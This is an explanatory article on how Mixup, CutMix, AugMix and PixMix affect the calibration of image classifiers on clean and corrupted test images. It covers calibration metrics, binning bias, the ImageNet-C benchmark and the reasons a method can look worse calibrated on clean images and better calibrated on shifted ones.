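# Calibration of image classifiers trained with Mixup, CutMix, AugMix and PixMix when test images are corrupted or shifted

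## What does it mean for a classifier to be calibrated on shifted images?

An image classifier is a model, usually a neural network, that sorts images into a fixed list of classes and assigns a probability to its choice. Its training images are often altered during training so that it handles new images better, a practice called data augmentation. Mixup, CutMix, AugMix and PixMix are augmentation methods that blend images. Mixup and CutMix blend two training images and their labels. AugMix blends an image with altered copies of itself, PixMix blends it with unlabelled pictures, and both leave the label unchanged. The choice of method affects both how often the classifier is right and the probabilities it assigns. These are separate matters, since a classifier can become more accurate and still assign badly wrong probabilities.

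Those probabilities matter when people act on them. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) describes how a clinic might send images with low-probability predictions to a physician and let the rest through. A wrong prediction with a high probability would then escape review. This risk grows when the images in use differ from the training images, for example because of fog, camera shake or heavy compression.

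### Logits, confidence and calibration

For an image and $K$ possible classes, the network outputs $K$ real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The network predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and that value is the confidence, $c$. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network predicts the first class with a confidence of 0.67.

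A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy: of predictions made at 70% confidence, 70% are right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition, for a predicted class $\hat{Y}$ and a true class $Y$, as

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid C = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

This concerns only the predicted class. A network could meet the condition and still give poor probabilities to its second and third choices.

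The probability on the left is taken over a population of images, so calibration is a property of a network and a population together. A network calibrated on one population may not be calibrated on another. Under dataset shift, the test images differ from the training images while the set of classes stays the same. Test images from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution, which here means the clean test set. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) report in *AUGMIX* that error for networks of that time rose from 22% on ordinary ImageNet test images to 64% on corrupted ones, a drop in accuracy of 42 percentage points. If a network was calibrated on the clean images, its average confidence would also have to fall by 42 points just to keep matching its accuracy.

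The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy on a test set. It is positive when the classifier is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident.

### The measures, with a worked example

The signed gap can be zero for a badly calibrated network, if overconfident and underconfident predictions balance. The common measures therefore compare confidence with accuracy at each level of confidence. Since hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence, researchers group them into bins $B_1, \dots, B_m$ of similar confidence and compute the accuracy, $\text{acc}(B_i)$, and the mean confidence, $\text{conf}(B_i)$, of each bin. With $n$ predictions in all, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

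$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\bigr|$$

In the usual version the bins have equal width, such as fifteen slices of the range from 0 to 1. Adaptive ECE uses bins with equal numbers of predictions, so that the weights all become $1/m$:

$$\text{adaptive ECE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \bigl|\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\bigr|$$

The RMS calibration error squares the differences before averaging and takes the root at the end:

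$$\text{RMS} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{|B_i|}{n}\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B_i) - \text{conf}(B_i)\bigr)^2}$$

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the squared distance between the whole vector of probabilities and the right answer, averaged over the test images, where $y_{jk}$ is 1 for the true class of image $j$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_{jk} - y_{jk})^2$$

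A simpler version of the Brier score uses only the confidence $c_j$ and whether the prediction was right. It is the average of $(c_j - r_j)^2$, where $r_j$ is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this version equals the squared RMS calibration error plus the average of $a(1-a)$, where $a$ is the accuracy at each confidence level. The second term shrinks as the network's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones, so the Brier score combines calibration with how informative the predictions are.

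Three hypothetical classifiers each make ten predictions, sorted by confidence into two bins of five. Classifier A makes five predictions at confidence 0.9 and five at 0.7, and gets three right in each bin. Its accuracy is 0.6 in both bins, so its confidence is too high by 0.3 in the first and 0.1 in the second. The ECE is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.2$, and the RMS error is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.09 + 0.5 \times 0.01} \approx 0.224$. Its mean confidence is 0.8 and its overall accuracy is 0.6, so the signed gap is +0.2.

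| Classifier | Upper bin | Lower bin | Signed gap | ECE | RMS error | Brier (right or wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 3 of 5 right | 0.7, 3 of 5 right | +0.2 | 0.2 | 0.224 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.7, 5 of 5 right | 0.5, 3 of 5 right | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.224 | 0.17 |
| C | 0.9, 3 of 5 right | 0.5, 3 of 5 right | +0.1 | 0.2 | 0.224 | 0.29 |

A is overconfident throughout, B is underconfident throughout, and C is overconfident when its confidence is high and underconfident when it is low. All three have the same ECE and the same RMS error, because the absolute value and the square both discard the sign of the gap between confidence and accuracy. This omission is serious for blended training, because a method that lowers confidence everywhere would help A and harm B, and the ECE alone is not enough to predict which would happen.

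A low ECE also doesn't show that a classifier is useful. On a test set with a thousand equally common classes, a network that ignored the image and gave each class a probability of 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated, because its accuracy and confidence would both be 0.1%.

### What binning does to the figures

ECE depends on the number of bins chosen. Classifier C's ten predictions give an ECE of 0.2 with two bins. With a single bin, the ECE of the same predictions drops to 0.1 because the overconfident and underconfident halves partly cancel. With one bin per prediction, it rises to 0.46 because the accuracy of every bin is either 0 or 1.

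Both effects occur in real measurements. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) describe the cancellation inside bins. They also note that networks make most of their predictions with near-full confidence, so one or two equal-width bins supply most of the ECE. Their ranking of methods for correcting confidence depended heavily on which measure they used.

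Having too few predictions per bin has the opposite effect, which is easiest to see with a classifier that has no calibration error. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated such a classifier with the spread of confidences of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes). They drew 200 predictions at a time and computed the ECE with fifteen equal-width bins. Across a million repetitions, the ECE came out well above zero. Bins with equal numbers of predictions gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width.

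The upward bias also depends on accuracy, which is a further problem for shifted images. Minderer and colleagues derive the bias in the squared error for a bin of $n_i$ predictions. When the confidences in the bin are nearly equal, it is about $a(1-a)/n_i$, where $a$ is the accuracy in the bin. Hendrycks and colleagues used bins of 100 predictions for AugMix. With bins of that size, a perfectly calibrated classifier would show an RMS error of about 2.2% if its accuracy were 95% in every bin, and about 5% if it were 50%. Corruption lowers accuracy towards 50%, so some of the apparent loss of calibration would arise even if the network stayed perfectly calibrated. This effect is small relative to large errors (a true 20% would be measured as roughly 20.6%) but not relative to errors of a few per cent. A bigger test set does not reduce the bias if the bins stay at 100 predictions, because it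 only adds more bins.

Minderer and colleagues also found a nearly linear relation between ECE and classification error across a family of residual networks on ImageNet, once they had corrected each network's average confidence. Whether the more accurate networks looked better or worse calibrated depended on the number of bins used to compute ECE.

ECE and RMS values from different papers are therefore not directly comparable. On the same bins, the RMS error is never smaller than the ECE, but the ratio between them varies. The two are equal if every bin is off by the same amount, while the RMS error is about 3.2 times the ECE if all the error is in a tenth of the predictions. Papers also seldom use the same bins. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins with equal numbers of predictions, and the AugMix experiments used bins of 100 predictions each,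 which gives 100 bins on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. The direction of a difference between two methods can be compared across papers, with some caution, if each paper measured both methods in the same way.

Two metrics with similar names are also easy to confuse. The "adaptive calibration error" of Nixon and colleagues computes an error for each class and averages them, whereas adaptive ECE, as *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) defines it, uses only the predicted class. The survey reports that the adaptive versions are less sensitive to the number of bins than the equal-width ones. *V-ECE* (2026) still lists the number and placement of bins as a weakness of ECE, and proposes replacing the bins with a second classifier that learns where the first one is too confident.

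### The test sets

Most of the evidence on shift comes from ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, and from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

ImageNet-C is the standard corrupted version of ImageNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They altered the ImageNet validation images with 15 types of algorithmically generated corruption: three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each type has five severities, which makes 75 corrupted copies of the validation set. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, together called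 CIFAR-C, apply the same scheme to the CIFAR test images. The protocol allows ordinary augmentation during training but discourages training on the test corruptions.

The design is useful for calibration work because all 75 copies are made from the same photographs with the same labels, so any change in the signed gap comes from the corruption and not from a different choice of pictures. But severity levels are only ordered within a corruption type. Fog at severity 3 may hide an object that a brightness change at severity 3 leaves clearly visible, and an average over types at one severity mixes easy sets with hard ones.

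A researcher can also tune a method to a benchmark without meaning to. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained networks on images overlaid with shifted or otherwise distorted copies of themselves. Geometric distortions greatly reduced error on motion-blurred images. No training image contained motion blur, but a picture overlaid with displaced copies of itself looks blurred. They then used a neural network's features to measure the distance between each of 512 augmentation schemes and each corruption in CIFAR-10-C. For 12 of the 15 corruption types, this distance had a rank correlation above 0.6 with test error. They also built ImageNet-C-bar and a CIFAR counterpart from corruptions that are far from the original ones by this measure, and augmentation methods designed for robustness did markedly worse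 on them. Their experiments measured error, not calibration, but if an augmentation is accurate on ImageNet-C because it resembles the corruptions, it may be well calibrated there for the same reason.

The remaining sets contain different pictures. ImageNet-V2 is a new test set whose makers closely followed the original labelling procedure, so its shift is the mildest of these. ImageNet-R contains renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings, cartoons and sculptures. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches of the ImageNet classes. ImageNet-A contains photographs that people can classify, selected because a 50-layer network misclassified them.

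These four test sets have no graded severity levels, so each gives one figure per network and can't be used to tell whether calibration declines gradually or all at once. The images in ImageNet-A were selected because a particular network misclassified them, so similar networks have low accuracy on it, and their signed gap will be close to their mean confidence. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, Minderer and colleagues follow the custom of keeping only the logits for the 200 classes in the set before computing probabilities. Dropping the other 800 classes can raise accuracy but not lower it. Confidence rises on every image where the network's first choice is among the 200 classes, but it can fall where the first choice was one of the 800. The same network would therefore have a different calibration error in a paper that kept all 1,000 classes.

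### Calibration worsens as the shift grows

The main result concerns the limits of temperature scaling, which divides a trained network's logits by a single number $T$. The user fits $T$ on held-out images to maximize the probability the network assigns to their true labels. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence and a $T$ below 1 raises it, but neither changes the predicted class. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%, and it did about as well or better on their other image sets. However, the method assumes that the held-out images and the test images come from the same distribution.

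Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, dropped that assumption. They trained two residual networks, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with random crops and horizontal flips as the only augmentation, and tested both on 16 types of corruption at five severities, 80 corrupted test sets in all. (The sixteenth type is probably one of the extra types that Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied beyond their 15.) They compared the plain network with six methods for getting better probabilities. The three most relevant here are temperature scaling, fitted on clean images; dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at test time and averages many predictions; and an ensemble, which averages ten networks trained from different random starts. The table gives the quartiles of ECE over the 80 corrupted sets.

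| Method | CIFAR-10: lower quartile | median | upper quartile | ImageNet: lower quartile | median | upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

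For the plain CIFAR-10 network, confidence and accuracy differ by about 13 points on a typical corrupted set, and by 29 points or more on a quarter of the sets. These quartiles pool all corruption types and severities, so the upper quartile does not correspond to severity 4. Ovadia and colleagues show results by severity only in box plots, where accuracy falls and ECE rises as the corruption gets stronger. They report this pattern for every method.

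Temperature scaling still reduced calibration error on shifted images, but by a smaller fraction where the error was larger. On CIFAR-10 it cut the median error by about three fifths and the upper quartile by less than two fifths. On ImageNet it cut them by 29% and 21%. This pattern would be expected if heavily corrupted images require a larger $T$ than clean images do, and a user who has only clean held-out images cannot know how much larger. In the same study, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113 on a non-image task, predicting clicks on advertisements.

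The Brier scores look much less dramatic. On ImageNet the median for the plain network is 0.733, and temperature scaling moves it only to 0.726, because most of the score reflects wrong predictions that no rescaling can repair. (The formula in the paper divides by the number of classes. With 1,000 classes no score could then exceed 0.002, so the tabled values must leave the division out.)

ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so the table does not establish that the networks were overconfident. They probably were, however. Hendrycks and colleagues describe modern networks as overconfident on clean data and far more so under shift, and a correction that usually lowers confidence helped on the corrupted images.

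Ovadia and colleagues also found that better calibration on clean test images did not usually bring better calibration under shift, which matters when choosing a method. The CIFAR-10 results hint at this, since the ensemble is worse than temperature scaling at the lower quartile (0.031 against 0.022) but much better at the upper quartile (0.110 against 0.180). Size did not explain the ensemble's advantage, at least on CIFAR-10, where networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium and strong corruption. The study covers one convolutional architecture per image benchmark, and Minderer and colleagues later found that calibration on ImageNet-C deteriorated more slowly in some newer designs.

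Ensembles performed best on most measures, but they require training and running several networks (five gave most of the benefit). None of the seven methods altered the training images. Hendrycks and colleagues, who published AugMix later the same year, cite the result among their reasons for trying to alter them.

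## What do Mixup, CutMix, AugMix and PixMix do to training images and labels?

All four methods change the images that a network trains on and leave its architecture alone. Their effect on confidence depends heavily on the labels that go with those images, because of the loss that training minimizes. A label is a vector $y$ with one entry per class. Normally it is one-hot, with a 1 for the true class and 0 everywhere else. Training adjusts the network to lower the cross-entropy between the label and the predicted probabilities $p$:

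$$\mathrm{CE}(p, y) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log p_k$$

With a one-hot label, the cross-entropy keeps falling as the predicted probability of the true class approaches 1, so a network that already classifies all its training images correctly can still lower its loss by becoming more confident. Mixup and CutMix produce split labels, such as 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat. For that label, the loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network predicts exactly those probabilities, and it rises to 0.93 if the network predicts 0.95 dog and 0.05 cat. AugMix and PixMix change the image but keep the one-hot label.

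### Mixup and CutMix

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, pick two training images $x_i$ and $x_j$ at random, draw a weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and train on

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)\,x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)\,y_j$$

Mixup blends two images pixel by pixel, so the result looks like a double exposure. The weight $\lambda$ is drawn from a Beta$(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution, which is symmetric about 1/2. At $\alpha = 1$, every weight is equally likely. With smaller $\alpha$, $\lambda$ tends to fall near 0 or 1, so one image dominates. With large $\alpha$, it stays near 1/2. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, Mixup approaches ordinary training.

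Zhang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR. On ImageNet, values from 0.1 to 0.4 improved accuracy, while large values made the network underfit. Blending three or more images brought no further gain. Blending only images of the same class, which leaves every label one-hot, did not produce Mixup's gains in accuracy, so the split labels seem to contribute to those gains. *CalibrateMix* (2025) adapts Mixup to training sets where the network predicted most of the labels, and avoids pairing two images with predicted labels because both labels may be wrong.

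Yun, Han and colleagues (2019), in *CutMix*, objected that Mixup's images look unnatural and confuse the network about where the object is. Their method cuts a rectangle out of one image and fills it with a patch from another:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_A + (1-M) \odot x_B, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_A + (1-\lambda)\,y_B$$

Here $M$ is a mask with 0 inside the rectangle and 1 outside, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. $\lambda$ is again drawn from Beta$(\alpha, \alpha)$, with $\alpha = 1$ in all the CutMix paper's experiments. For an image of width $W$ and height $H$, the rectangle has sides $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ and $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ and a random position, so it covers a share $1-\lambda$ of the image. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.75, the patch in a 224 by 224 pixel image is 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the area, and the label becomes 0.75 for the first class and 0.25 for the second.

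Area is a crude measure of how much of each object remains visible. The label is the same whether the patch hides the dog's head or only the grass behind it.

### How much the labels soften

For two images of different classes, the larger label weight is the larger of $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$. Its average is 1/2 plus the average distance of $\lambda$ from 1/2:

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(\lambda, 1-\lambda)] = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{B(\alpha,\alpha)} \int_{1/2}^{1} \Bigl(\lambda - \frac{1}{2}\Bigr)\lambda^{\alpha-1}(1-\lambda)^{\alpha-1}\,d\lambda = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\alpha\, 2^{2\alpha} B(\alpha,\alpha)}$$

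The beta function $B(\alpha,\alpha)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and the substitution $u = \lambda(1-\lambda)$ solves the integral. At $\alpha = 1$, $B$ is 1 and the formula gives 1/2 + 1/4 = 0.75, the correct value for a weight spread evenly between 0 and 1. The table also gives the share of pairs in which one image has more than 95% of the weight. The last two rows are for RegMixup, a variant of Mixup that Pinto, Yang and colleagues proposed in 2022.

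| $\alpha$ | Average larger weight | Pairs with a weight above 0.95 | Where researchers used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 76% | Mixup on ImageNet (Pinto) |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 58% | Mixup on ImageNet, ResNets (Zhang) |
| 0.3 | 0.87 | 46% | Mixup on CIFAR (Pinto) |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 36% | Mixup on ImageNet, ResNeXts (Zhang) |
| 1 | 0.75 | 10% | Mixup on CIFAR (Zhang), CutMix (Yun) |
| 10 | 0.59 | about 0% | RegMixup on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet |
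| 20 | 0.56 | about 0% | RegMixup on CIFAR-10 |

The 0.75 is only approximate for CutMix, because a rectangle near the edge of the image can extend past it and cover less than its intended share. Pairs of the same class also raise the average slightly, because they keep a one-hot label. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so one random pair in ten is of the same class and the average at $\alpha = 1$ is 0.775.

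Results labelled "Mixup" can therefore involve quite different amounts of label softening. Yun and colleagues tried $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 1$ for Mixup in their ImageNet comparison and kept 1, far above the range that Zhang and colleagues had recommended. They also trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training set), whereas Zhang and colleagues trained for 90 or 200. On CIFAR, the AugMix and PixMix experiments used a weight decay (a penalty on large network weights) of 0.0001 for Mixup and 0.0005 for the other methods, so the Mixup results in those two papers reflect the lower weight decay as well as Mixup itself.

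### What softer labels imply for clean images

A Mixup network's confidence on clean images depends on how precisely it can infer $\lambda$ from a blended image. If it could infer $\lambda$ exactly, its outputs would match $\lambda$, and it would treat a clean image as a blend with $\lambda = 1$, so its confidence there would be close to 1. If it could infer only which image dominates, it would minimize its training loss by giving the dominant class the average weight every time, including on clean images. With $\alpha = 1$ on CIFAR-10, its confidence on clean images would then be 77.5%, but its accuracy would be about 96%.

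*Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) derives the classifier that Mixup would produce if the network could represent essentially any function. Under mild conditions on the data, this classifier also minimizes the ordinary loss on the clean training images, so Mixup does not limit its confidence on them. The paper also constructs a dataset where the classifier does not minimize that loss.

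A less flexible model has to compromise between Mixup's targets. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives the example of a classifier with a single input, $x$, and an S-shaped response. A quarter of the labels are positive at $x = -1$ and three quarters at $x = 1$. Ordinary training reproduces those frequencies exactly. Under Mixup, the target probabilities lie on a straight line between the two points, which an S-shaped curve can't follow, so the best fit shifts slightly. If the two inputs are equally common and $\lambda$ is uniform, the best prediction at $x = 1$ falls from 0.750 to about 0.748. The example proves that Mixup can disturb a calibrated fit, but the effect is too small to account for a large loss of confidence.

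*On Mixup Regularization* (2020) rewrites Mixup as ordinary training on transformed images and labels plus random noise that averages to zero. The transformed label is a weighted average of the original label and the class frequencies. The weight on the original label is the average larger weight from the table. Each image is averaged with the mean training image using the same weights. Clean test images are not averaged this way, so they have more contrast than the transformed images the network was fitted to. Whether the network's confidence is correspondingly higher on clean images depends on how it extrapolates, which can't be determined from the label-weight formula or this rewriting.

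Measurements also suggest that a network's confidence does not simply match the average label weight. In *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025), the distribution of confidence peaks at 1.00 without soft labels and at about 0.99 with Mixup. The fitted temperatures in *RegMixup* (Pinto, Yang and colleagues, 2022) show more clearly whether confidence is too low or too high. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the average label weight is about 0.88 on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on CIFAR-100. The paper's two Mixup networks were right on 96% and 97% of CIFAR-10 test images, and the best temperatures were 0.82 and 0.73, so confidence needed raising. On CIFAR-100, the same two architectures were right on 80% and 83%, and the best temperatures were 1.21 and 1.09, so confidence needed lowering.

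Mixup thus left the networks underconfident where their accuracy was above the average label weight and overconfident where it was below. This pattern is at best a rough guide, because it comes from only four networks, and the same architectures trained without Mixup needed temperatures well above 1 on both datasets. Still, it suggests that the same $\alpha$ can be too strong for an easy dataset and too weak for a hard one.

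### RegMixup

Pinto and colleagues attribute Mixup's low confidence to the lack of clean images in its training. The chance of drawing $\lambda$ at exactly 0 or 1 is zero, so the network learns to predict softened labels for every image. This explanation is less convincing when $\alpha$ is small. At $\alpha = 0.1$, half of all blends give one image more than 99.9% of the weight, so those blends are practically clean.

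Their method, RegMixup, puts the clean images back. For each clean image $x_i$ it also makes a Mixup blend $\tilde{x}_i$, and adds the two losses:

$$\mathrm{CE}\bigl(p(x_i), y_i\bigr) + \eta\,\mathrm{CE}\bigl(p(\tilde{x}_i), \tilde{y}_i\bigr)$$

The RegMixup paper sets $\eta = 1$, which gives the losses on clean and blended images equal weight, and chooses $\alpha$ by accuracy on held-out images. For plain Mixup, the chosen $\alpha$ was 0.3 on CIFAR and 0.1 on ImageNet. For RegMixup, it was 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. RegMixup can use nearly even blends because the clean loss maintains performance on ordinary images. It takes about 1.5 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 1.2 times for Mixup.

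Averaged over the clean and blended halves of the loss, RegMixup's label weight is about 0.79 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.78 at $\alpha = 20$. Mixup's is 0.87 at $\alpha = 0.3$, so RegMixup softens labels more overall. But RegMixup only softens the labels of images that are obviously mixtures, and a clean image always has a weight of 1.

Pinto and colleagues tested the effect with a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. They took 1,000 pairs of images from different classes, made 20 blends of each pair with $\lambda$ running from 0 to 1, and measured the entropy of the predictions, which is high when the network spreads its probability over several classes. The ordinary network had low entropy for all blends. The Mixup network had higher entropy at almost all values of $\lambda$, including those near 0 and 1, where the images are barely blended. With RegMixup, entropy was very low near 0 and 1 and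 high in between.

### AugMix

AugMix starts from a single image and never brings in a second one. In the AugMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues build each training picture as follows:

1. Make three altered copies of the image. For each copy, apply a chain of one, two or three randomly chosen operations, such as rotating, shifting or posterizing (reducing the number of colour levels), at random strengths where the operation has one.
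2. Draw three weights that sum to one from a Dirichlet distribution, the extension of the Beta distribution to several weights, and average the copies with them.
3. Draw a weight $m$ from a Beta distribution and blend the average with the original.

In symbols,

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x)$$

By default both distributions have $\alpha = 1$, so on average half the weight stays with the unaltered image. Long chains of operations can make an image unrecognizable, and the averaging limits that damage while keeping the variety.

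The full method makes two such pictures from every image and gives the label to neither. The cross-entropy applies only to the original. The altered pictures enter through a consistency loss, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the network's three sets of probabilities:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{v=0}^{2} \mathrm{KL}\bigl[p_v \,\|\, \bar{p}\,\bigr], \qquad \bar{p} = \frac{1}{3}(p_0 + p_1 + p_2)$$

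Here $p_0$ is the network's predicted probabilities for the original image, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are those for the altered images, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The loss is zero only if all three sets of probabilities are identical. With two classes, suppose the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 on the original and 0.8 and 0.6 on the altered images. It predicts "dog" all three times, but the divergence between the three predictions is still 0.095. The consistency loss therefore penalizes changes in confidence even when the predicted class stays the same.

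For AugMix, Hendrycks and colleagues used the operations from AutoAugment, an earlier augmentation method, except those that overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C: contrast, colour, brightness, sharpness and Cutout (which blanks out part of the image). They also used no noise or blur. These exclusions follow the benchmark's rules, but the training images can still resemble the test corruptions. AugMix averages rotated and shifted copies of an image, and the result can look like motion blur, as it did in the experiments of Mintun and colleagues.

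### PixMix and IPMix

In *PIXMIX*, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021) add outside pictures that belong to none of the classes. They collected 14,230 fractals from an art website and 4,700 feature visualizations, synthetic images that strongly activate particular units in a neural network. They chose both for their complex structure, since they believe random noise adds disorder to an image but little structure.

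PixMix starts with either the clean image or an altered copy, chosen with equal probability. It then runs a random number of mixing rounds, from zero to $k$, with $k = 4$ in the main experiments. Each round combines the current image with either a new altered copy of the original or a picture from the collection, by addition or multiplication. The weights are random and need not sum to one, so a round can change brightness and contrast as well as content. The training label remains the original class.

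If $k = 4$ and every option is equally likely at each choice, as in the paper's simplified code, one training image in ten would only be cropped and flipped, and about 39% would contain no fractal or feature visualization. PixMix therefore regularly trains a network on clean images with one-hot labels, as RegMixup does, whereas Mixup, strictly speaking, never does.

Keeping the label assumes that the object is still recognizable. The AugMix paper gives the counterexample of a colour change, which can turn a picture of one bird into a plausible picture of another species. The one-hot label is then wrong, but the loss still rewards confidence in it.

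*IPMix* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2023) combines elements of the other methods without splitting the label between classes. Each chain applies ordinary image operations or mixes in a fractal, either across the whole picture or inside a patch, which may be a square or a long thin "scar". As in AugMix, the method then averages the chains' outputs using Dirichlet weights and blends the result with the original image using a Beta weight. Huang and colleagues state that their operations are disjoint from the ImageNet-C corruptions, but their examples include brightness, which is one of the 15 corruption types.

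### Two recipes under the name AugMix

In the PixMix paper, Hendrycks and colleagues trained AugMix without its consistency loss, because that loss requires at least three times the memory per batch. Without it, the blended images can affect training only if they carry the label themselves, so the network learns to assign a one-hot label to them directly.

An experiment in the AugMix paper gives the cost in accuracy for a 40-layer wide residual network:

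| Training | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Error on CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping only | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| AugMix without the consistency loss | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| AugMix with the consistency loss | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the augmented images. This may not be true of calibration, because the consistency loss acts directly on the predicted probabilities.

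A row labelled "AugMix" in a results table may refer to either recipe. Pinto and colleagues used the original code and training procedure, which include the consistency loss. Huang and colleagues probably used the full recipe too. They report a mean corruption error (error relative to that of AlexNet, an older network) of 68.5% for AugMix on ImageNet-C, close to the 68.4% in the original paper, whereas the PixMix paper reports 71.0%. The two papers also differ in their ImageNet training. The original AugMix network was trained from scratch for 180 epochs, whereas the networks compared in the PixMix paper started from an already trained ResNet-50 and were trained for 90 more.

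## Why can a method worsen calibration on clean images and improve it on corrupted ones?

Corruption usually lowers a network's accuracy faster than its confidence. Training shapes confidence on images like the training images, but doesn't force it to match accuracy on a foggy photograph. The signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) therefore rises as the images get worse. This moves the gap further from zero if the network is already overconfident on clean images, but if the network starts out underconfident, the gap first moves towards zero, so calibration improves before it deteriorates.

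### An invented example

The numbers in this table are invented. Both models have the same accuracy, and the second model's confidence is 12 points lower throughout.

| Images | Accuracy | Baseline: confidence | Baseline: signed gap | Second model: confidence | Second model: signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 95% | 98% | +3 | 86% | −9 |
| Severity 1 | 88% | 95% | +7 | 83% | −5 |
| Severity 2 | 82% | 92% | +10 | 80% | −2 |
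| Severity 3 | 75% | 88% | +13 | 76% | **+1 (best calibrated)** |
| Severity 4 | 66% | 84% | +18 | 72% | +6 |
| Severity 5 | 54% | 78% | +24 | 66% | +12 |

The second model's gap crosses zero between severities 2 and 3, so its absolute gap falls from 9 points on clean images to 1 and then rises to 12. The baseline's absolute gap starts at 3 points and keeps rising. The baseline therefore looks better on clean images, but the second model looks much better over the five severities, where its absolute gap averages 5.2 points against the baseline's 14.4.

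If a method lowers confidence by $d$ points, a gap of $g$ becomes $g - d$, and

$$|g - d| < |g| \quad \text{exactly when} \quad g > d/2.$$

In the example, the lower confidence improves calibration wherever the baseline is overconfident by more than 6 points, which it is from severity 1 onwards. Whether a method helps therefore also depends on how overconfident the baseline is.

The ECE is never smaller than the absolute signed gap but can be larger, so the second model's ECE at severity 3 could be well above 1 point.

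*Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration* (Wen, Jerfel and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar explanation. Adding Mixup to ensembles of wide residual networks worsened calibration on clean CIFAR images and improved it on corrupted ones. On clean CIFAR-100 images, only the models trained with Mixup were underconfident, and the Mixup ensemble was more underconfident than the single Mixup network. Wen and colleagues note that networks tend towards overconfidence as corruption grows, so a bias towards low confidence no longer harms calibration.

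The same pattern appears in comparisons of architectures rather than augmentation methods. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) tested six ImageNet architectures. The three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on clean images, and their ECE fell as ImageNet-C severity rose. The older ones were overconfident, and their calibration steadily worsened. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe shift, so an underconfident network may not become overconfident within the benchmark's five severities. The newer networks differ from the older ones in architecture, pretraining and regularization, so the comparison doesn't show which of these made them underconfident.

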